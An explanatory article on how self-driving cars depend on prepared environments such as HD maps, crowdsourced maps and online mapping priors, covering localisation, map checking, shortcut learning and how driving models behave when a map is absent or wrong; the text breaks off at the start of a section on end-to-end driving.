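# Dependence on Prepared Environments: Detailed Maps in Self-Driving Cars and What They Show About AI Safety

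## What does it mean for a driving system to depend on a prepared environment?

A driving system depends on a prepared environment when its safe behaviour relies partly on something people set up before the journey, such as a detailed map, a chosen service area or a remote helper. A car may keep clear of a utility pole because its map marks a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. If the map lacks that edge, the car has only its sensors and driving software to avoid the pole, and they may not be enough. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists a missing edge as one of several conditions for the type of collision that one of its cars had with a utility pole in Phoenix that May.

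This kind of help is not a fault in itself, and it probably makes the car safer on most days. But a car that can recognise the pole behaves the same as a car that only has the edge stored in its map, until the edge is missing from the map.

### The driving task and who answers for it

A self-driving system works in roughly five steps. It senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). It then works out exactly where the car is, often by matching sensor readings to a map. This step is called localisation. Next it predicts where other road users will go, plans a path, and controls the steering, brakes and accelerator. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, describe the usual software as separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. The alternative is end-to-end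 driving, in which one trained model turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. A map can be used at nearly every step. Besides helping to locate the car, it narrows down the lanes a turning lorry could take and marks the edges that a planned path must not cross.

It then matters a good deal who has to catch a mistake. In driver assistance, the human does. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes Level 2 automation as continuous help with both steering and speed while the driver stays fully responsible. From Level 3 up, the system handles all aspects of driving, though at Level 3 a driver must still be available to take over. These levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. In driverless operation, no one in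 the car is there to step in.

The levels of driving automation do not rank skill. An online essay, *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, argues that an advanced Level 2 car might be hard to tell from a robotaxi, and that it is Level 2 because the manufacturer states that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. The system therefore also depends on an attentive driver. The same software without that driver is a different system, and nobody has yet measured its safety record.

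### What people prepare in advance

An HD map (high-definition map) records the positions of lanes, road edges, signals and signs to within centimetres, so a car can hold its lane where snow has covered the paint. An SD map (standard-definition map) is an ordinary navigation map, which shows the left turn at the next junction but not the exact line of the kerb.

Both are priors, meaning any information that a system holds before it senses the present scene. A prior need not be a finished map. *D2HDMap* (Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for online mapping, which means drawing a local map of lanes and road edges from the sensors while driving. The system starts with two priors: the invisible line that a car would normally follow along each lane, and its own predictions from earlier in the drive.

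Scaffolding, the broadest of these terms, covers any support outside the trained system that good behaviour may depend on, including the HD map, the boundary of the service area, and the remote helper who advises a car stuck at a blocked junction.

Privileged information is information that a system has in training or testing but may lack, or have only in worse form, on the road. For example, in one version of their experiments, Shon and colleagues supplied an HD map as the prior. The map contained the same lane dividers, crossings and boundaries that the model was supposed to find, and it was free of errors, "essentially ground truth" in their words. A car on a real street may have a map that roadworks have made outdated.

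An automated driving system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, gives environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as examples. A robotaxi service might keep to one mapped district and stay off the road in heavy snow. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft UN rules on automated driving required manufacturers to describe such limits. A UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

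A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and the conditions in which it is used. A model trained in Boston encounters one when it drives in a city with different lane markings, as does a car whose usual street gained a traffic island overnight. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of shift that look alike in the data: a change in the world and a fault in the pipeline that feeds the model. In driving, a new kerb is an example of the first and a corrupted map file is an example of the second. Their worked case is about predicting which customers will leave a company, but their warning that noticing a shift does not reveal how it affects the model applies to driving too. Engineers call a system brittle when a modest shift causes a sharp loss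 of performance.

### Using a support, needing it, and failing without warning

People often run three different things together when they say that a car "relies on its map".

A car uses its map if it consults the map to learn about a bend beyond the range of its cameras, but stays in its lane perfectly well when the map fails to load. A car needs its map if it cannot find its lane without it. Such a car may still be quite safe, provided that it detects the missing map and pulls over. A car fails without warning if it follows an outdated lane line into a new kerb at normal speed because nothing in the system detects the error. This can happen even if the car doesn't need its map. A car could drive almost as well without the map and still steer into the kerb whenever the map is out of date, because its software gives the map priority over conflicting sensor data.

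A simple comparison keeps these apart. Take a fixed set of driving scenes and let R be the rate of safe behaviour over them. Measure R with the support correct, with the support absent, and with the support wrong. Then

- loss when absent = R(correct) − R(absent)
- loss when wrong = R(correct) − R(wrong)

Removing an input to measure how much the system needed it is an ablation, and it gives the loss when absent. The loss when wrong requires a conflict test, in which the map shows one thing and the sensors another. With invented figures of 99, 95 and 80 per cent:

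| Map | R | Loss | Unsafe runs per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99% | none | 1 |
| Absent | 95% | 4 points | 5 |
| Wrong | 80% | 19 points | 20 |

The ablation shows a loss of four points, while the conflict test shows a loss nearly five times as large. An engineer who ran only the ablation might reasonably conclude that the car hardly needs its map.

The third condition matters most, not only because its rate of safe behaviour is the lowest but also because a wrong map is harder to detect than a missing one. Software can check whether a map has loaded, and if it has not, the car can slow down, stop or hand over to a person. No equally simple check exists for a map that has loaded but is wrong, so the car continues at its usual speed. The problem is also hard to see in an average. Suppose that the map is correct on 98 runs in 100, absent on one and wrong on one. The overall rate of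 safe behaviour is then 0.98 × 99 + 0.01 × 95 + 0.01 × 80 = 98.77 per cent, less than a quarter of a point below the best case, yet the 1 per cent of runs with a wrong map account for about a sixth of all unsafe runs.

The losses need to be weighted by how often each condition occurs. On these figures, absent maps would do more harm in total than wrong ones if maps were absent about five times as often as they were wrong. A value of R(wrong) also means little unless the tester says which error it covers, since "wrong" could describe a lane line ten centimetres out or a missing traffic island.

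Shon and colleagues' results allow something close to this comparison. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the lane dividers, crossings and road edges that the system draws match the true ones. This score measures map quality, so it is only an indirect indicator of safe driving. The system scored 44.8 with a correct prior of lane-following lines and 37.8 without the prior. The researchers also added random errors to the car's estimated position, which put the prior in the wrong place. The score fell to 36.0 when the errors had a typical size of one metre, and to 31.8 at two metres. A badly placed prior was therefore worse than no prior, even though the training had included errors of this kind. The position errors also displaced the system's running record of its own predictions, so the misplaced prior may not account for the whole drop.

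### Why training produces dependence

A car can come to depend on its map without anyone designing it to. Training rewards a model for accurate output, so the model learns to use whatever in its input predicts that output well. If the map is always right in the training data, it predicts the output very well, and the model learns to rely on it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this pattern in general terms. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. In a toy example, a small network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When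 the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were but nothing useful about the shapes themselves.

The same happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token on the scan, and it used how common pneumonia was at each hospital to make its predictions.

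Ordinary testing misses this because researchers usually make a test set by shuffling all their data and setting some aside. The test examples therefore come from the same distribution as the training examples and contain the same coincidences. With the stars and moons, at least three rules pass the test: judging by shape, counting the white pixels (the moons are smaller), and going by position. No number of extra examples from the same source will separate them. In driving, "stay inside the edge on the map" and "stay inside the kerb" give the same path on every street where the map is correct, so a test on those streets with that map cannot show which rule the model has learned.

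This leaves open which rule a given training run will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) took up that question in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit the early data equally well, since both give growth of 0.2 a day. But in the standard model β = 0.3 leads to a peak with about 30 per cent of the population infected at once, and β = 0.7 to a peak below 5 per cent.

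Large networks that score alike on a normal test can also behave differently on unusual inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On the normal test, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. A copy's score on the normal test did little to predict its score on the pixelated images. Similarly, two driving models trained by the same procedure could score equally on the usual benchmark but behave very differently when the map is wrong.

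D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a harder case, in which any model must use the bad cue to score well on the data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected some of the doctors' judgement, so a model that ignored them would have been less accurate. A perfect HD map seems closer to the ink than to the random seed. It contains facts about the road that the cameras cannot pick up, such as what lies behind a parked lorry, and a model would have to use them to score as well as possible on the training data.

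*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) refines this account by separating how reliably a cue predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, called availability. The researchers built artificial data with two cues, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other less reliable but much stronger in the input. Networks could come to rely on the stronger cue. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and greater depth increased it. Clean lines in a map file are probably far easier to extract than a kerb in a dim camera image, so if the finding carries over to maps, a network might favour the map even where the camera is more reliable.

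However, models do not always learn a misleading cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes tests in which classifiers learned four of five planted cues as shortcuts. Only testing the trained model can show whether it has learned a particular cue. Underspecification also makes comparisons between models less reliable. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a study of medical imaging, shows that because of variation between random seeds, more evidence is needed to call one model better than another.

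In driving, the most telling example is a model's dependence on the car's speed reading. Li and colleagues tested VAD, an end-to-end model, on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. They measured the gap between its planned path and the human driver's, averaged over the next three seconds. The gap was normally 0.37 metres. It rose to only 0.46 metres when they blanked out every camera image, even though the model could no longer detect anything. For a version without the speed reading in its planner, the gap was 0.72 metres. When the researchers kept the camera images and halved the speed reading, it was 3.19 metres. The wrong reading therefore widened the gap by 2.82 metres, about eight times the 0.35 metres added by leaving the reading out.

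Much of this is due to the data. In 73.9 per cent of nuScenes the car is driving straight ahead, where carrying on at the present speed is nearly always right. A small network with no cameras, working from the car's motion and a driving command, scored 0.35 metres, slightly better than VAD. But this measure made the small network look better than it was. Li and colleagues also counted how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road, and for VAD the rate rose from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent when its cameras were blanked. So the cameras did help, in a way the standard measure barely captured. The tests also used only recorded drives, so no car followed the planned paths.

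Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) traces the fault to the architecture, which mixes in the motion data so early that the planner can bypass the scene, and proposes processing scene and motion data separately before combining them. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, instead change the training to weaken misleading correlations, and report better robustness to biased data. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge for end-to-end driving, and says it is unclear whether the gains from newer models that work with both images and language reflect causal reasoning or further shortcuts in the language.

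For maps, Shon and colleagues offer the closest parallel. They tested their models on streets away from the training area to avoid geographic leakage, in which a model scores well because it remembers a place. Their model with the error-free HD prior scored 80.7, and 38.4 without the prior. They suggest that training with such a prior encourages a model to memorise "the answer key" instead of learning to infer the road. The drop is large, but it does not establish that the model had become worse at inferring the road, because the version trained with only lane-following lines scored slightly lower without its prior, at 37.8. Most of the difference between the two drops comes from the models' scores with their priors. The tests did not examine whether the HD-map model would follow the map or the cameras when given an outdated map, which would bear more directly on safety.

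## How does a car drive with a detailed map made in advance?

Before Waymo's cars carry passengers in a new area, staff drive sensor-equipped vehicles down each street and record it in three dimensions with lidar. They turn the recording into a map with lane lines, signals and speed limits, and test the map before sending it to the fleet (Waymo, 2020). Each car then finds its position by comparing the map with live sensor readings, and it needs the correct position to use anything else in the map.

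### Building and checking the map

Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, follows much the same steps. According to Amazon Science's *How Zoox vehicles find themselves in an ever changing world*, the company surveys cities with Toyota Highlanders that carry the robotaxi's full set of sensors. The lidar produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots that mark where laser pulses hit something. Software removes people and vehicles from the point cloud, because a van parked on the street on survey day would otherwise appear in the map as part of the street. Engineers then merge the overlapping point clouds and add speed limits, traffic light positions, one-way streets and zones to keep clear.

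An HD map has several layers. *SceneEdited* (2025), a benchmark for map updating, distinguishes a base layer of points, a semantic layer with lanes, crossings and signals, and a real-time layer for things like roadworks. The layers go out of date separately. For example, when a crew repaints a lane, the semantic layer becomes wrong but almost all of the base layer is still accurate.

*High-definition road map generation from mobile mapping data* (Breggion, Alicandro and colleagues, 2026) describes the work involved in mapping about 10 km of urban motorway in Naples. The team drove at about 40 km/h, well below the equipment's limit of 100 km/h, to capture more points on the lane markings, and went out early in the morning so that fewer vehicles blocked the view. They made one run along each carriageway and another for the ramps and interchanges. The survey produced 3.5 billion points, about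 12,200 panoramic images and roughly a terabyte of intermediate files.

Software helped most with the early sorting, such as separating the road surface from barriers and poles. It helped much less with turning the detected objects into a complete map. A car also needs a record of which lanes continue into one another and which lanes a junction connects, and a list of paint marks does not include these connections. Breggion and colleagues drew the lanes over a flattened overhead image of the road and set the connections to match the real interchange. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes map production as costly manual work, with people annotating the road to the centimetre and then validating the result.

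The Naples team then checked that lanes continued without gaps, that lane counts added up where lanes merged and that the road's height did not jump. They also ran free software that flags faults such as a missing link at a junction. In *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification*, He, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested how well these automatic checks work. They generated maps of four German cities from public geographic data and, in a separate test, planted defects. The checks found every planted defect of the types considered and raised no false alarms.

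But a map can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the street. If a city has added a third lane to a two-lane road, the old map is still internally consistent. Finding the error requires comparing the map with the road itself or with a better measurement of it, and better measurements are hard to get. The Naples team could not close the motorway to survey it with more precise instruments, so they relied on the overlap between runs and on the quality figures from their positioning system.

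They also describe an error caused by the ground moving. Their map uses a European coordinate system that moves with the Eurasian plate, while some satellite positioning services use a global one. The two systems drift apart by about 2.5 cm a year, or 25 cm in ten years. A car that mixes them without converting will misjudge its position by the accumulated gap, unless it can measure its position against the map directly.

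### Finding the car's position on the map

Satellite positioning alone is too coarse to keep a car in its lane in a city. It can be off by a metre or more even with high-end equipment, and it gets worse between tall buildings and in tunnels. To locate a car more precisely, Levinson, Montemerlo and Thrun (2007), in *Map-Based Precision Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments*, used lidar to map how strongly the road surface reflects infrared light, with pixels 5 cm across. Paint and asphalt reflect differently, which creates a pattern that software can match. The car kept many guesses about its position, compared its live lidar readings with the map at each guess, and favoured the guesses that fitted. This method was accurate to about 10 cm, more than ten times better than conventional methods based on satellites and motion sensors. The researchers report results in bad weather, in dense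 traffic and without a satellite signal.

In 2010, Levinson and Thrun, in *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps*, changed what the map stored. For every 15 cm square of ground, their map held the average brightness and how much the brightness varied between readings. It varied a lot where many cars drove during the survey and little on quiet patches of asphalt. The map took up about 10 megabytes per mile and was divided into tiles, so the car needed to hold only the nearby ones in memory.

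The search itself ran as follows. The software started from the satellite estimate and considered every position within several metres of it, in steps of 15 cm. At each candidate position it laid the live readings over the map and scored the fit square by square. For one square the score was

- fit = exp(−(m − z)² / (2(s + t)²))

where m is the average brightness in the map, z is the average brightness in the live readings, and s and t are their standard deviations. Multiplying the scores of all the squares gave the fit of the whole candidate position. (Levinson and Thrun raised the scores to a power below one, because errors in neighbouring readings are not fully independent.) Bayes' rule then combined this fit with what the car already had reason to believe:

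- P(position given readings and map) ∝ P(readings given position and map) × P(position)

The last term came from the satellite estimate and the previous round of the search. The software then averaged the candidate positions, giving more weight to the most probable ones. Picking only the best one could have made the estimate jump between two similar candidates and the car swing from side to side.

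An example with invented numbers shows why the stored variation helps. Suppose the map gives a square a brightness of 100 and the live reading is 120. If the two standard deviations add up to 10, the fit is exp(−2), or about 0.14, and the mismatch counts heavily against the candidate position. If they add up to 40, the fit is about 0.88 and the mismatch hardly counts. Levinson and Thrun also set a minimum for the combined standard deviation. Without it, a freshly resurfaced patch of road could have ruled out the correct position, because its brightness would have changed since the map was made but varied little in either the map or the new readings.

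To test the method, the researchers mapped a large city block in July and drove round it three times in September, for about ten minutes in dense traffic. Matching cut the typical sideways error from 66 to 9 cm and the typical error along the road from 87 to 12 cm. Much of the error along the road was a steady offset of about 75 cm, which the search removed. It would correct an offset between coordinate systems in the same way. The car later drove several hundred miles in traffic without a localisation failure.

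These figures measure agreement with the map. Levinson and Thrun had no independent record of where the car had been, so they compared the live position estimates with a slower, more thorough alignment to the same map. The 9 cm accuracy therefore does not measure how well the map matched the street.

The search returns a best-fitting position even when the map is old. At a demonstration in Manhattan, the 2010 car stayed in the centre of its lane although the street layout had changed considerably since the survey. Engineers want a localisation system to tolerate such changes, but this tolerance makes a good fit weak evidence that the map is up to date. If a road crew moves one lane line by a metre, nearly everything else still matches, so the planner gets a very precise position relative to a line that is no longer there. Large enough changes can make the search itself fail, and Levinson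 and Thrun name severe weather and severe changes to the surroundings as limits of their method.

Present systems use the same principle with more sensors. Zoox combines map matching with satellite signals, wheel speeds, accelerometers and gyroscopes. It says its system is accurate to a few centimetres and checks the car's position hundreds of times a second. In *Precise Localization in High-Definition Road Maps for Urban Regions*, Poggenhans, Salscheider and Stiller match detected markings and road borders to those already in the map, without a special localisation layer. This simplifies the map, but a single repainted line might then cause errors in both the estimate of where the car is and the decision about where it may drive.

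### What the map adds at each later stage

Traffic lights are the clearest case of a map helping the sensors. Lidar and radar cannot read the colour of a standard light, so the car depends on its cameras. Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, used a map to predict where each light should appear and to record what it controls. Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015) point out that searching the whole image raises the risk of false detections. They limited the search to a region sized to the uncertainty in the map and the car's position. This uncertainty matters because a sideways error of one metre shifts the expected direction of a light by about one degree at 50 metres and by nearly six at 10 metres.

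If workers have moved a traffic light, the software may search the wrong part of the image and find nothing. This is a nuisance if the car then stops and waits, but dangerous if it treats the junction as having no lights. If the map links a light to the wrong lane, the car can read the colour correctly and still obey the wrong signal.

The software uses the map to predict what other drivers will do, since the map shows the lanes and rules they are likely to follow. In Waymo's example, a car approaches from a side street, and the map shows that it faces a stop sign. The software therefore predicts that the car will stop, and reacts if it is coming too fast to do so. Waymo's maps also distinguish real driveways from shopfronts that look like driveways because they have roller shutters and lowered kerbs. If the city has removed the stop sign but the map still shows it, the software predicts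 that the other driver will give way, so it may brake late. A driveway missing from the map is more dangerous than an imaginary one, because a car can emerge from it unexpectedly, while the imaginary one only causes some needless caution.

The map also marks where the car may drive and under what rules. Waymo's map includes San Francisco's "Safety Zones", where a car generally may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 mph. Verger's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos* reports that the company's maps can also include "implied stops" in car parks without proper signs. A road edge missing from the map removes a limit on the planned path, as in the Phoenix collision with a utility pole. A misplaced line can be worse, because it makes a forbidden area look legal. Chris Gibson, an engineering manager at Zoox, says that if a street's double yellow lines have moved since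 the survey and the car fails to detect the change, it could drive into oncoming traffic.

The map is the only source of detail beyond the range of the sensors. One example, from He and colleagues, is a sharp bend just after the top of a hill, where the slope hides the curve from the cameras. If a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) must slow to 15 for the bend, and the map shows the bend, the car can start braking 100 metres ahead at a gentle 2 metres per second squared. If the map shows a straight road and the cameras detect the bend only 50 metres ahead, the car has to brake twice as hard. On a wet road, or with less warning, it may not slow down in time. A well-placed sensor could have shown in time that the map was wrong in the other cases, but no sensor on board can do so here until the car is nearly at the bend.

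He and colleagues also warn that a map defect can spread, since localisation, perception, prediction and planning all use the same map. Several parts of the system may then give consistent results because they share the same error.

### Keeping the map current

Waymo's cars compare live sensor data with the stored map. When a car detects a closed road, it can choose another route and alert the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. For lasting changes, such as a new crossing, the cars upload what they recorded and the company updates the map. Waymo said in 2020 that most of this process was automated and that its mapping team checked some of the changes.

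A map update helps only the cars that come later, so the first car to reach a changed road has to cope with an outdated map. Taylor Arnicar of Zoox recalls a survey car following a truck while a worker on it repainted the lane line in a new place. No mapping operation could have kept up with that, so Zoox's staff treat the map as a guidebook that may be wrong. An onboard monitor looks for differences between the road and the semantic map. If the car can't identify a safe path with enough confidence, it can request help from a remote operator, who might send it a series of points to follow around roadworks. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* calls reliably detecting every local change an open problem.

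### Waymo's case for its maps

Waymo explains its current position on maps in two posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). The August post describes the map as "another input", like the sensors, and compares it to memory. Waymo says the map helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and frees onboard computing power for whatever is new or moving.

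Waymo also uses maps to "jump-start" validation in a new city, so that its service can run without a driver from the first passenger's trip. Because the maps already record every junction, Waymo can presumably test its software in simulations of the city's actual streets before anyone gets in a car.

According to the December post, one part of Waymo's main model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle at the roadside. Both feed a component that predicts what other road users will do, plans the car's path and produces HD maps. Because Waymo's models can produce maps as well as use them, they are closer to the online mapping systems described in the next section. Neither post explains how a car weighs the stored map against its sensor data when the two conflict.

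A separate onboard layer checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. This protects against bad choices by the planner. Whether it also protects against a bad map depends on where the layer gets its road data. According to the December post, the model's structured outputs, which include "roadgraph elements" (roughly, lanes and how they connect), make safety checks possible while the car is driving. Waymo doesn't specify whether those elements come from the stored map or from live sensors. If they come from the map, a road edge missing from it will also be missing from the check, whereas live sensors would give the check a chance of catching the error.

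These are all Waymo's own statements, and the company has an interest in the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with its long head start. In the accompanying interview, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more of them removed. He added that better AI cannot fully make up for a missing HD map either. The first remark describes an ablation, at least informally, but public documents do not show how Waymo's cars perform without the map or with a wrong one.

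A car could depend heavily on its map even if the map is only one of several inputs. VAD had several inputs too, and it relied heavily on one of them, the speed reading. Waymo's system is very different and may well handle a bad map gracefully. Waymo's posts show that its cars use their maps but don't show how much the cars need them.

### Crowdsourced maps as a middle course

Mobileye, which supplies cameras and chips for driver assistance, gets its map data from ordinary customers' cars. It calls the system Road Experience Management, or REM, and the resulting map the Roadbook. *REM™ Gives Our Autonomous Vehicles the HD Maps They Need* (2021) explains that each car processes its camera images on board and uploads only a short description of the road, about 10 kilobytes per kilometre. The descriptions cover lane markings, kerbs, signs, telephone poles and other landmarks. A typical North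 American car would send about 200 megabytes a year, according to the company's *The why and how of making HD maps for automated vehicles*. Software in the cloud combines the descriptions, compares them with the existing map and updates it where they differ.

Unlike a conventional survey, the Roadbook is designed to be accurate relative to the car. Mobileye's *HD Maps vs AV Maps* (2021) argues that a car needs everything within about 200 metres to be in the right place relative to itself, but doesn't need the exact global coordinates of a sign miles away. Mobileye says a car can be located in its map with a precision of 10 cm. The map also records which light belongs to which lane and how fast traffic usually moves, regardless of the posted limit. Some of this information comes from observing how people drive, so the map will include their good and bad habits.

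The Roadbook is also very compact. Mobileye says its map of some 25,000 km of road in Japan takes up 400 megabytes, or 16 kilobytes per kilometre. Levinson and Thrun's 2010 map, which stored an image of the road surface rather than a list of features, needed about 6 megabytes per kilometre, nearly 400 times as much. Mobileye also says it mapped Japan in 24 hours, which must refer to processing, because customers' cars had to collect the data first.

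A crowdsourced map is still a stored map, so every error described above can still happen. Crowdsourcing changes how long the errors last. Suppose the software waits for five matching reports before it changes the map. On a main road where an equipped car passes every ten minutes, it will have them within an hour. On a side street with two such cars a day, it will take about two and a half days. More equipped cars shorten the wait, but the first ones to reach a changed road will still have the old map.

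Researchers disagree about which sensors these cars will carry. The 2024 survey *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* describes one group that relies on a single cheap camera and consumer-grade positioning, and another that expects lidar to become affordable for mass-produced cars.

### The cost of mapping a city

It is hard to find a traceable price for mapping a city. In an article from UKi Media & Events, Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, puts the conventional method at about $10 million per city. He sells the competing method, and he gives no breakdown, named city or number of kilometres, so the figure is not reliable enough to use as an estimate. *The development and application of Taiwan HD Maps for smart mobile mapping* (Hsieh, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) gives no single price because costs depend on the required precision, the data format, the scale of production and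 the regulations.

Hsieh and colleagues describe the work that Taiwan's official mapping procedure requires. Surveyors plan the job and then measure the exact locations of control points, which are used to align the scan with the ground. They scan the road, process the data, draw the map, and check both the point cloud and the finished map. Control points are expensive to set up in mountains and along highways, so the researchers propose taking some from aerial photographs instead.

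Driving the streets is probably a small part of the cost of making a map. Surveying a city with 2,000 km of streets in both directions at 30 km/h would take one car about 133 hours, or 17 eight-hour days. In Naples, at 40 km/h, each carriageway took about a quarter of an hour, and the team then had a terabyte of files to deal with. Most of the expense likely comes from drawing, linking and checking the lanes, and from repeating that work whenever a street changes. Waymo says that AI now keeps its maps continuously updated, which should lower the cost, but its posts give no hours or prices.

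He and colleagues show one way to avoid the survey. Their software works out the lanes from public data on each road's centreline, width, number of lanes and direction of traffic. This is much cheaper where such data exist, but the lane lines are calculated rather than measured. A road seven metres wide with two lanes would presumably get two lanes of 3.5 metres each, even if the painted line runs well off centre.

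## How does a car drive without such a map, and what does it still depend on?

A car without an HD map has to work out the lanes and road edges from its sensors as it drives. The two main methods are online mapping and end-to-end driving. An online mapping system redraws a local map for the planner many times a second, while an end-to-end model may never produce a map that a person could inspect. Neither method relies on stored lane lines that can go out of date, but both still depend on a good deal that people prepared in advance.

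### Drawing the map on the move

Suppose a car with six cameras approaches a junction with a kerb on its right. The kerb appears as a slanting line in the front camera's image, but the planner needs its position on the ground in metres. A neural network first converts each image into a grid of features, numbers that represent the edges and textures in each patch. The software then has to move these features into a view from above.

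On a flat road this is simple geometry. If the camera is at height h and a point appears at an angle θ below the horizon, the distance to the point is

- d = h / tan θ

With the camera 1.5 metres above the road, a mark 10 degrees below the horizon is about 8.5 metres away. If the car's nose dips by a tenth of a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the distance estimate is off by about 9 cm. For a mark 30 metres away, the same dip causes an error of about a metre. Real roads also slope, which is one reason to learn the projection from data instead.

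Later work followed the approach of HDMapNet, which Qi Li, Yue Wang and colleagues published in 2021. A small network learns to convert each camera's features into features for a patch of ground, and the software uses each camera's known position on the car to place the patches in one shared grid. The grid covers 60 by 30 metres in cells of 15 cm. The system can also add features from lidar.

A decoder then predicts, for each cell, whether it contains a lane divider, a crossing or a road edge, and in which direction the line continues. It also gives each cell a set of numbers that should be similar for cells on the same line. Ordinary software uses these numbers to group the cells and joins each group into a line, such as a kerb. This last stage is easily disrupted. For example, if a parked van hides part of the kerb, the grouping could produce two kerbs with a gap between them.

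MapTR, by Bencheng Liao, Shaoyu Chen and colleagues (2023), skips the joining step. It starts with a fixed set of candidate lines and shapes, each made of 20 points. The decoder repeatedly compares the candidates with the features in the overhead grid and moves their points. It then outputs each candidate's coordinates, type and confidence score, and the software discards candidates with low scores.

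Training such a model raises a problem of order, because a kerb is the same kerb whichever end the list of points starts from. MapTR therefore measures the error as

- error = the smallest total distance between predicted and true points, over all valid orders

A kerb might have true points at 0, 10 and 20 metres along the road. If the model outputs the same points starting from the far end, comparing them in the listed order gives errors of 20, 0 and 20 metres, a total of 40 metres even though the line is perfect. If the comparison also allows the reverse order, the error is zero. A crossing is a closed shape, so a list of its 20 points can start at any of them and run in either direction, which gives 40 valid orders.

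The smallest version of MapTR handled about 25 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, so a car at 50 km/h would move a little over half a metre between maps. A later version, MapTRv2, can also draw lane centrelines.

Both systems learned from the nuScenes recordings, with correct answers taken from HD maps of the recorded streets. A car that uses such a system can do without an HD map of the street it is on, but only because somebody made HD maps of other streets.

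### Adding an ordinary map and a satellite image

Cameras can't show the lane behind a lorry, and they do badly in the dark. Researchers therefore give online mapping systems priors that are much cheaper than an HD map. *Driver2Map* (Yin, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses two, an SD map and a satellite image, both from Google Maps. The satellite image shows finer detail than the SD map, except where buildings or other objects hide the road.

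Driver2Map combines these sources in stages. It projects the camera features into a view from above, giving each camera the most weight in the area it faces. It then adds the SD map to clarify the road layout, and the satellite image to fill in the details. The output is a grid with a label for each cell, so a planner that needs lines would still have to extract them.

The priors have to line up with the road. For each region, the researchers picked matching points by hand and fitted a conversion between the two sets of coordinates:

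- x′ = ax + by + e
- y′ = cx + dy + f

Three pairs of points are enough to determine the six unknowns, and extra pairs help average out errors. A trained component then corrects the small offsets that remain. But the points the researchers matched came from the detailed road map in nuScenes. In a city without such a map, engineers would need some other accurate reference. Otherwise, they would risk the problem Shon and colleagues found, where a badly placed prior was worse than none.

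The last stage fills in markings that other vehicles hide. Yin and colleagues trained it by blanking out patches of HD maps and having it restore them. This probably helps on most streets, since lane lines usually continue behind a lorry. But if the lorry is hiding a new traffic island, the system could draw a lane straight through it. The planner needs a way to distinguish lines the sensors detected from lines the software filled in.

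### Going straight to a path

On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call (Tesla, 2026), Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI, described its end-to-end strategy as "pixels in, controls out". Engineers usually start by training such a model to imitate human drivers. They record people driving, give the model the sensor data from each moment, and adjust it until its planned path is close to the one the person took.

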